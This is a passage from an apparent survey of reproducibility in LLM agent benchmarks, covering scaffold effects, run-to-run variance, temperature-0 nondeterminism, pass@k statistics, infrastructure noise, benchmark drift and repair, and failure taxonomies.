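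The port also changed more than the scaffold. Zhu and colleagues rewrote τ-bench's tools as functions that load, change and save local files, and they gave the judge a written description of each expected outcome. They took the comparison scores from earlier publications, so the model versions may differ too. For some web tasks, most of the change came from the environment. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on BFCL's web searches rose from 22.5% to 59.0% when UniACE supplied saved pages, but only to 24.5% on the live web.

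The drops in DeepSeek-V3.2's τ²-bench scores raise the same doubt. Under UniACE's own failure categories, 62% of this model's failure labels across the benchmarks are for unreadable output or exhausted step limits, which suggests that the model was a poor fit for the scaffold.

To separate the two explanations, a team could run τ-bench's original scaffold with the ported tools, files and grader. If GPT-4o scored about 61% again, the port would be sound and the new scaffold would have caused the drop. Without that check, the Retail figures show that a published ranking failed to replicate but not why, and they are weak evidence about either model.

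### Swapping only the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, comparing τ-bench's four scaffolds while keeping the tasks, environment and grader fixed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on 15 tasks, with one attempt per task. The largest shift they found was 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and the noise from single attempts was about as large as the spread. The sample is too small to show how much the scaffold matters on τ-bench.

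*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* includes a larger test, with three models, three scaffolds and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one retries failed calls, summarises old steps and offers fewer tools. The full one adds self-checks, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Each figure is the mean percentage of tasks solved over two runs.

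| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Scores changed by 8.5 to 13 points when the same model ran in a different scaffold, and by 2.5 to 5 points when a different model ran in the same scaffold. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The paper uses such results to argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

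The ratio depends heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard and made the minimal scaffold deliberately bare. The ratio would shrink with a wider range of models or a narrower range of scaffolds. Buchanan and colleagues note that Terminal-Bench's developers found the choice of scaffold mattered less on average than the choice of model.

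A different model ranks first under each scaffold in the table. The two runs of each combination differed by at most one point, so this result is fairly stable for these 100 tasks. But neighbouring models are only 0.5 to 3 points apart, and their order could easily change on another 100 tasks.

The size of a scaffold's effect can also depend on the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, repaired 28 of them and ran OpenAI's models in Terminus-2 and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Moving from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 20 points and GPT-5.4 mini's by about 30. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the standard time, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so most of the original gap came from speed. A second team using the same code but a longer time limit could find a much smaller effect and wrongly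 conclude that the first result was an error.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. They used 29,923 rollouts from the nine benchmarks on the HAL leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, treats two scaffolds like two examiners who mark the same candidates. For $n$ tasks it is

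$$\rho = \frac{V_M + V_{MT}/n}{V_M + V_{MT}/n + V_{MS} + V_e/n}.$$

$V_M$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and $V_{MT}$ reflects their different strengths on particular tasks. $V_{MS}$ reflects how much better some models suit particular scaffolds, and $V_e$ is the remaining variation. The two scaffolds rank the models in nearly the same order if $\rho$ is close to 1, but the ranking in one does not help predict the ranking in the other if $\rho$ is close to 0.

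The estimates run from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. They are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, but these two intervals don't overlap, so agreement between scaffolds probably differs by benchmark. A ranking that holds after a change of scaffold on one benchmark may not hold on another.

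Two scaffolds may also reach the same total score by solving different tasks, and another team can discover this only from task-by-task results. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models.

### What the score is a score of

Evaluators have responded to these findings in three ways, and each supports a different kind of claim.

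| Practice | Example of a claim | What another team needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model in one fixed scaffold | Model A beats model B in this scaffold | The same scaffold, version and limits |
| Treat model and scaffold as one system | This system solves 65% of the tasks | The same system, including any closed parts |
| Run every model in several scaffolds | Model A usually beats model B | The original scaffolds for a reproduction, or other comparable ones for a replication |

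UniACE uses a fixed scaffold, and Epoch AI recommends the simple mini-SWE-agent for comparing models on SWE-bench Verified. This practice needs few resources and is easy to reproduce, and it means the scaffold alone can't explain a difference between two scores. The main objection is that the ranking may not hold with other scaffolds, as the table of three models and three scaffolds illustrates. Developers may also train a model with particular tool conventions, which gives it an advantage in any scaffold that shares them. A fixed scaffold can also hide real differences between models by doing the hard parts of the task, as ComtradeBench's did.

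Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for measuring the whole system, since that is what software developers use. They work at the company Tessl and have built such a system. Their main evidence is a list of nine scaffolds from Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, all running Claude Opus 4.6. The scores range from 58.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8% for ForgeCode. The standard errors or margins for these entries are at most 2.9 points, so chance can't explain the whole range.

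Rankings of complete systems are also more reliable than rankings of the underlying models. Across the nine HAL benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate reliability at 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for models. These estimates describe how well a ranking would carry over to similar tasks. In calculating them, the researchers treat a good match between model and scaffold as a real advantage rather than an error.

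Someone choosing a coding product needs this kind of score but can learn little from it about the model alone. The score may also go out of date when the developer updates the scaffold, and nobody can reproduce it if the old version is no longer available. Some of a system's lead may come from tuning to the benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a method that automatically rewrote a scaffold and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Gorinova and colleagues want each leaderboard entry to include at least one test that changes something other than the model, which would help readers see where a gain came from.

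Only tests in several scaffolds can support a general claim about models. With many tasks, the reliability of a model ranking based on $a$ scaffolds approaches

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M + V_{MS}/a}.$$

Suppose that lasting differences between models contribute as much variance as the models' fit with particular scaffolds. Reliability then can't exceed 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.75 with three, however many tasks are added. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, in the HAL data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

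The obvious objection to testing more scaffolds is cost. Hardy and colleagues put the full set of HAL evaluations at more than $47,000, and each additional scaffold requires more runs. But smaller tests can be affordable. The experiment with three models and three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified had a reported total cost of about $216.

Choosing the scaffolds is harder. Using several near-copies will make a ranking look more robust than it is, while including a deliberately bad scaffold may create disagreements between rankings that no user would encounter. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how different two scaffolds are, so a claim that a ranking holds "across scaffolds" should name the ones tested.

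If a team wants to make a claim about models and has a large task budget, the evidence favours using part of that budget to test the models on a second, independently built scaffold. If the ranking changes, the original result still holds for the first scaffold, but the team shouldn't present it as a general ranking of the models. One scaffold is enough for a claim about a product, if the team identifies the exact version.

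### The minimum description of a scaffold

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "harness card" that records the scaffold's settings, from its tools to its permissions. Gorinova and colleagues ask leaderboards to require much the same versions and hashes as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template. Buchanan and colleagues show a compact way to report settings: they list each scaffold's defaults once and then only the changes for each model. Apart from the prompts, another team needs at least the following:

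- **Version:** the repository and commit, or the exact version of a closed product, along with any local changes.
- **Model settings:** the reasoning effort, temperature and maximum output length that the scaffold requests. Reasoning effort can change the quality of the answers even when the model's name stays the same.
- **Tools:** every tool available to the model, the format of calls and errors, and any rule that hides some tools on some tasks.
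- **History:** the maximum context length, the point at which summarising begins, and what the scaffold keeps, deletes or retrieves. The full scaffold in the SWE-bench experiment, for example, has a cap of 32,000 tokens and retrieves up to five relevant older steps.
- **Errors:** which failures trigger a retry, how many attempts the scaffold makes, and what it does with a reply it cannot parse.
- **Limits:** the maximum number of steps and tokens, and the time allowed for each step and for the whole task.
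- **Stopping rule:** what counts as a final answer, and whether unfinished work still goes to the grader when a limit ends the rollout. In Buchanan and colleagues' runs it did, and 11.8% of the graded rollouts that ran out of time passed.

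## Environments, hardware and chance

A second team can run exactly the released prompts and scaffold on the same tasks and still get a different score. The difference may come from chance, from having more or less memory, processing power or time, or from something that has changed since the first evaluation, such as a website, a software package or the model a provider serves under a given name. More runs average out chance, but they don't correct for a memory shortage or a package that is no longer available online, because these affect every run.

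### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much chance affects results on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 rollouts in total. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Half of their results are below.

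| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8–32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2–21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4–26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8–25.2 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8–65.0 |
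| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 60.6–66.6 |

In each of the twelve setups, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Two teams each running a setup once would usually see a smaller gap, because they would rarely get the two extremes. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs differ by 1.7 points on average and by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty. These differences are large enough to produce many of the two- or three-point improvements that papers report from one run.

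Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any model in either scaffold. Some standard deviations rose, but the increases may not be real because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower in nano-agent at temperature 0, so a team that chose this setting for reproducibility would have evaluated a much weaker agent.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

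The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first sum, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute the probability of each token, and the order of those additions can vary.

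*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that identical requests to a model get different results mainly because the load on the server varies. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many requests arrive at that moment. The software splits its sums differently for large and small batches, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server and a quiet one. Many engineers instead blame parallel hardware, on the theory that the cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. The post disputes this because repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gives the same bits every time, and the calculations a model needs to produce a token can all behave this way.

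If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the agent then continues from a different text. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a task in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In one run the agent searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

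For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs diverged early, at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. Small differences can then grow over the rest of a long rollout.

Thinking Machines proposes software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. A team that serves an open-weight model itself can use it, but users of a closed model depend on the provider to do so. Even with this software, a different type of processor or software version may round differently. The environment also has to respond identically, which is hard to guarantee if the agent runs programs whose timing varies. For most agent evaluations, it is therefore more practical to accept the variation and measure it.

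### What repeated runs have in common

Several studies from 2026 looked at agents' behaviour as well as their success. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that require facts from more than one document, and ran each question ten times at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2. Across the models, answers were correct 82–87% of the time on questions with at most two sequences and 41–65% of the time on questions with four or more. Much of this gap comes from hard questions, which cause both more varied actions and more wrong answers. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weakened for the other models. Mehta also estimates that single-run evaluations would misrank the four models 29.3% of the time. Their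 scores formed two pairs, with less than two points between the models in each pair.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared how consistently agents chose tools with how consistently they used them. Six models, most from 2024 and early 2025, each attempted 19 office-style tasks ten times with simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two runs averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. The final messages were identical less than 5% of the time. About 60% of the divergences began in the first two steps.

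Yagubyan concludes that variation in tool arguments is mostly harmless because, unlike variation in the order of tools, it did not predict failure. This may hold for looking up a contact or booking a meeting but not for coding agents. In the Django example, both runs began with the same tool, a command line, and the argument made the difference. A measure that compares only tool names would have counted those first steps as identical.

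A team reproducing a result should therefore not expect the traces to match, but it can compare how often the agent succeeds on each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure based on these success rates, called outcome consistency. It is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task contributes 0 if the agent succeeds in exactly half the runs and 1 if it always or never succeeds, so an agent that fails every run is perfectly consistent. The measure also depends on the number of runs. A task with a true success rate of one half contributes 0.2 on average after five runs and 0.1 after ten, so two teams should use the same number of runs before comparing their values.

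A more capable model isn't necessarily more consistent, so a team can't assume it will need fewer runs. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that consistency was separable from ability in six systems on software tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. One suggested reason is that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task.

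### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

Pass@1 requires success in a single attempt, pass@k in at least one of $k$ attempts, and pass^k in all $k$, so the three metrics treat this variation differently. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. In the table, the first two agents are invented and the other two come from Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Agent | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) | pass^5 (%) |
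|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Solves every task half the time | 50 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |

Pass@1 alone does not determine pass@5 or pass^5. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 under 1%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

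To estimate these scores, a team runs each task $m$ times, where $m$ is at least $k$, and counts the successes $c$. It then considers every way of choosing $k$ of the $m$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

Suppose an agent solves a task in four of ten runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. At least one run succeeded in 100 of these, and all three succeeded in 4. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 100/120, or 83%, and the estimate of pass^3 is 4/120, or 3%.

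A high pass@k is useful only if the successful attempt can be identified, which a test suite can sometimes do, while an agent that handles refunds unsupervised needs a high pass^k. Mehta cites the τ-bench result that GPT-4o succeeded in 60% of single attempts but in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. To help others reproduce a score, the report must also state how many runs produced it, since "pass@1" can be the result of one run or the average of a hundred.

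### How far apart two scores can lie

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the agent solves task $i$. One rollout scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. That is 0 for a task the agent always or never solves, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The score of a team that runs $n$ tasks $k$ times each is the average of $nk$ rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of the score is

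$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nk}},$$

where the bar means the average over tasks.

Suppose an agent always solves a third of a benchmark's 500 tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. If $p$ is the agent's chance of solving a given task, the average of $p(1-p)$ across the benchmark is $0.25/3$, or 0.083. The standard error of the score is then $\sqrt{0.083/500}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, for one run and about 0.6 points for the average of five runs.

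A second team's score for the same agent has its own error. If both teams do the same number of runs, the difference between their scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\text{SE}$, because the variances add. When only chance separates the scores, the difference falls within 1.96 times that value in 95% of cases. The table applies this to the same mixture of tasks and to a benchmark of 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

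| Tasks | Runs by each team | Standard error of one score (points) | 95% of differences lie within (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 89 | 1 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 89 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

If one team runs 500 tasks five times and the other runs them only once, the limit is 2.8 points. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the single run, and the team with five runs cannot reduce that part.

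Agreement within these limits is weak evidence when the limits are wide. If two teams each run 89 tasks once and score six points apart, the result is consistent with both equal performance and a real difference. Each team needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one run, to detect a true difference of $\delta$ points 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. For $\sigma = 1.5$, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate 9 runs for a difference of two points and 36 for a difference of one.

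The common shortcut of computing the error from the overall score alone assumes all tasks are equally hard. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, it gives an error of 2.1 points, while the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5. With at least two runs per task, a team can instead estimate $p(1-p)$ for each task and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows why this is also better than taking the standard deviation of a few total scores. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance estimate from total scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from individual tasks.

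The formula fails if rollouts affect one another, as they did in WebArena, where earlier posts used up the allowance for later ones. A slow provider can also hurt every rollout run on the same afternoon. Spreading the runs over several days makes such shared problems visible.

### From these tasks to other tasks

The limits above apply to a fixed list of tasks, which is the right assumption for a reproduction because both teams run the same list. A claim about how well an agent fixes bugs in general needs a wider margin, because a different selection of bugs might have been easier or harder for the agent. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

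For generalized accuracy, the variance of $p$ between tasks adds a second term:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nk}}.$$

In the example with 500 tasks, $\text{Var}(p)$ is 0.167. The standard error is 2.2 points after one run and 1.9 after five, and it cannot fall below about 1.8 because repetition reduces only the second term. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between tasks made up 59% to 95% of the variance on a code benchmark, depending on the model. Unlimited repetition would therefore cut the standard error by 23% for the model that benefited most and by less than 3% for the one that benefited least. After a few runs, adding tasks reduces the standard error more than adding runs does.

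Published margins of error often leave out the variation from the choice of tasks without saying so. One entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard scores 83.8% with a margin of 1.2 points, from five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Even if all 89 tasks were equally hard, the standard error for new tasks would be 1.7 points, and unequal tasks make it larger. The published margin must therefore refer only to these 89 tasks. Wang calls this practice incorrect in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, since readers care about the ability behind the score. However, the narrow margin is the useful one for a team that wants to reproduce the entry.

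Comparing two models task by task makes the estimated difference between them somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Wang calculates the effect for two models that score about 50% on HumanEval. Their scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores which tasks each model solved, but by only 8 if the analyst compares them task by task. Also averaging over many runs reduces this to 2–4 points. Other researchers can make the task-by-task comparison only if both teams publish their results for each task.

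### Memory, processors and time

Different hardware can cause differences in scores that repeated runs will not remove. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in Anthropic's computing cluster, most of which were unrelated to the model.

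The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but a container system has separate settings for the allocation it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so the system killed any container as soon as it exceeded that value. The official leaderboard also followed the specification, but it ran on a service that let containers exceed the value briefly.

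Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement to no limit, and kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. The results fall into two ranges:

- **Up to three times the recommended resources:** infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly. Most of the rollouts that had crashed were on their way to failing anyway.
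- **From three times to no limit:** infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

The success rate rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the most generous, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.01). In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some LLMs begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The memory limit can therefore favour particular LLMs and could change their ranking, although Anthropic tested the effect rigorously only on its own models.

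The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times at each memory level, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. With the mixture of tasks assumed above, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.9 points, so chance could explain it. But the score rose with each increase in memory, and SWE-bench tasks need less memory, so a small real effect is plausible.

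Anthropic advises benchmark developers to specify both the resource allocation and the kill limit for each task, and to set them far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the allocation met this test. Anthropic also advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the two evaluations used matching, documented resources.

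Time limits can also affect scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed rollouts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. When the limit is set in clock time, a slow connection to the model leaves the agent time for fewer steps. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured the effect. A team that reruns the agent when the provider's servers are busier may therefore get a lower score with identical materials.

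The Terminal-Bench team applied Anthropic's method in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, and most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their maximum output. The drawback is that 4.0 puts little pressure on agents to be quick. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard entry and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, but success rates under generous limits don't reflect this difference. Other teams can reproduce a score under tight or generous limits if they know what the limits were.

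### When the environment changes

A benchmark can also change without anyone editing it, which researchers call drift. The basic defence is a container digest, which fixes the files the agent starts with but not what it downloads later. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed, ready-made images, but its tasks allowed internet access, and packages, public interfaces and web pages changed after the release. The release note for version 2.1 counts nine affected tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026), while Buchanan and colleagues count 12 of the 89. They removed the outside dependency where possible and otherwise fixed its version.

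A team can detect drift by rebuilding each task from scratch and running its reference solution, which is known to be correct. If the solution no longer passes, the task has changed. Buchanan and colleagues rely on this check because language models that reviewed the tasks often disagreed about which ones had drifted. The check can miss changes that affect only other solutions. For example, an agent's solution may depend on a package that the reference solution never uses, and it can break while the reference solution still works.

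Running tasks in a new container also exposes those that work only on their author's machine. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) use language-model agents to build benchmarks. They found that such agents may rely on software that is already installed, so their system reruns each task's scripts in a new container after every stage of construction. Of 196 finished tasks, 189 ran to completion with existing tools. But only 180 of the 198 tasks built met the original specification, so a successful run doesn't prove that a task tests the right thing.

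For tasks on the web, a team can save the pages and serve the copies to every agent. Other teams can then use the same content, but the evaluation no longer measures how well an agent handles the live web. The difference can be large, as it was for the web searches in UniACE. A snapshot must include pages that the original agent never opened, because a different agent, or the same one in another run, will follow other links. A report should include the snapshot's date and version, and what an agent sees when it requests a missing page.

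The model is the hardest part of an evaluation to keep unchanged. Downloaded weights stay the same, but a team using a closed model can at best use a dated version, if the provider offers one. The 2024 reruns of GPT-4 on HumanEval could separate the effect of a newer model only because the older version was still available. Even a dated version may keep the same name when the provider changes its hardware or serving software.

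The Holistic Agent Leaderboard recommends retesting agents at regular intervals to catch deterioration that would otherwise go unnoticed. If each test consists of five runs of the 500 tasks in the example, a change of less than 1.6 points cannot be distinguished from chance. A team that plans to compare scores over months could rerun one unchanged agent alongside each new one. If the unchanged agent's score moves by more than chance would explain, something outside the new agent has changed.

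### Repairing a benchmark

Buchanan and colleagues' audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found defects in 28 tasks. Of these, 16 had instructions that disagreed with the tests, 12 had drifted and 8 had unsuitable environments or resources, with some tasks having more than one fault. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before release, and the benchmark's developers had tried to cheat their own tests. The same audit method also found defects in tasks from other benchmarks. It flagged 14 in a sample of 34 that other researchers had taken from various benchmarks, and a manual review confirmed defects in 12.

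The repairs changed the pass rates on some tasks substantially. Averaged over agents, the pass rate on a task that requires one file to work as both C and Python rose from 5% to 80%, because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. On another task the rate fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken build had left the grader without the correct text to compare against and it had accepted wrong answers.

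Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. Scores changed much more. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12 points, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy, because most of the repaired tasks were hard and weak agents could rarely solve them even after the repair. No constant therefore converts an old score into a new one. A system that scores 75% on version 2.1 may be no better than one that scored 65% on version 2.0.

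A report that gives the benchmark's name only as "Terminal-Bench 2" could mean version 2.0, version 2.1 or Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released before 2.1 to fix problems in 2.0. Z.ai's changes to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. When instructions and tests conflicted, Z.ai usually changed the instructions to state what the tests required, whereas the 2.1 team more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Z.ai's version therefore gives the agent more information about the answer. Z.ai also adapted the tasks to Claude Code and added a warning to five of them that the agent cannot read images.

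Leaving the defects in place would keep old and new scores comparable, but the scores would partly reflect the defects. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a digest for every task and a public list of changes, which also allows partial comparison across versions. If a team has published its results task by task, others can recompute its score on the 61 tasks that version 2.1 left unchanged and compare it with a new agent's score on the same tasks, using a wider margin of error because there are fewer tasks.

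Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown how each update affects old scores. A change in the first number means that agents must be run again, for example because tasks or resources have changed. A change in the second means that the old rollouts only need regrading, and a change in the third means that the old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resources, so every earlier entry needs new runs. The six leading entries for version 2.1 cost between $134 and $2,059 each to run. A model that its provider has since withdrawn cannot be rerun, so its score applies only to the old version.

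## Failure taxonomies

Two agents can each solve 60% of a benchmark and fail the rest for unrelated reasons. One may write tool calls that its scaffold cannot parse, which a programmer could fix quickly, while the other misreads what its tools return. A breakdown of failures by category shows this difference, which is not visible in the score. The breakdown can also help a team find out why its rerun of a released agent scored lower than the original. If replies that the scaffold could not parse made up 2% of the original failures and 30% of the new ones, the team should check its parser before doubting the published result.

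Such a comparison works only if both teams would put the same rollout in the same category. To do that, they need to use the same definitions and agree on what a label describes.

### Four things a label can name

Suppose that a customer asks a shop's agent to refund their latest order, and the agent has 20 steps.

- **Step 2:** The agent mistypes the customer number and the lookup tool rejects it. The agent corrects the number in step 3.
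- **Step 5:** The agent requests the customer's orders. There are 14, oldest first, but the scaffold passes on only ten and gives no sign that it has cut the rest. The agent takes the tenth for the latest.
- **Steps 6 to 20:** The refund tool rejects that order as too old. The agent repeats the request until it runs out of steps.

| What the label names | Where it lies | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Visible symptom | Step 20 | Ran out of steps |
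| First error | Step 2 | Malformed tool call |
| Decisive error | Step 5 | Mistook an old order for the latest |
| Responsible part | Scaffold | Cut tool output without notice |

All four labels are accurate, but they could lead a team to different repairs. A team that counts symptoms may raise the step limit, which would only let the agent keep repeating a request that cannot succeed. If the team counts first errors instead, it may rewrite the description of customer numbers, even though the agent recovered from that error immediately.

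Researchers also define the decisive error in different ways. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first unrecoverable failure, which it also describes as the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. *AGENTRX*'s two descriptions can differ, because an agent may fail to recover from a mistake it could have fixed. In the refund example, the agent did not recover from its error at step 5, but it could have done so by asking for the missing orders after the first rejection.

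The choice of definition affects which step is blamed for a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' Who&When dataset includes a rollout in which several agents compare documents. The dataset's label is step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not open the documents. Barke and colleagues found that the coordinating agent recovered by handing the job to a file-reading agent. They blame step 33, where that agent saved a paper in one place and then tried to open it at a path that did not exist.

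The part responsible for a failure is often the hardest thing to identify, because the trace may contain no sign of the fault. One of Zhu and colleagues' web tasks was to name the headmaster of a British school. On the live web, the school's site blocked the agent's requests and the agent ran out of steps. With saved copies of the pages, the same agent answered correctly. A label such as "step limit exceeded" would make the first rollout look like a planning failure.

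### How the main taxonomies were built

AgentBench (2023) uses an early, simple scheme of five outcomes, one of which is success. Software can detect all five from how a rollout ends, so nobody has to interpret a trace, but the outcomes don't show why a rollout failed. For UniACE, Zhu and colleagues developed six failure labels by combining categories from AgentBench and three other benchmarks with patterns in their own traces. A language model reads each failed rollout, along with any error message and the grader's reasoning, and assigns one or more of these labels.

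MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (2025), classifies failures in systems where several agents work together. Experts read traces, and the developers revised the categories between rounds of labelling. According to *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working product, MAST's dataset now has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks.

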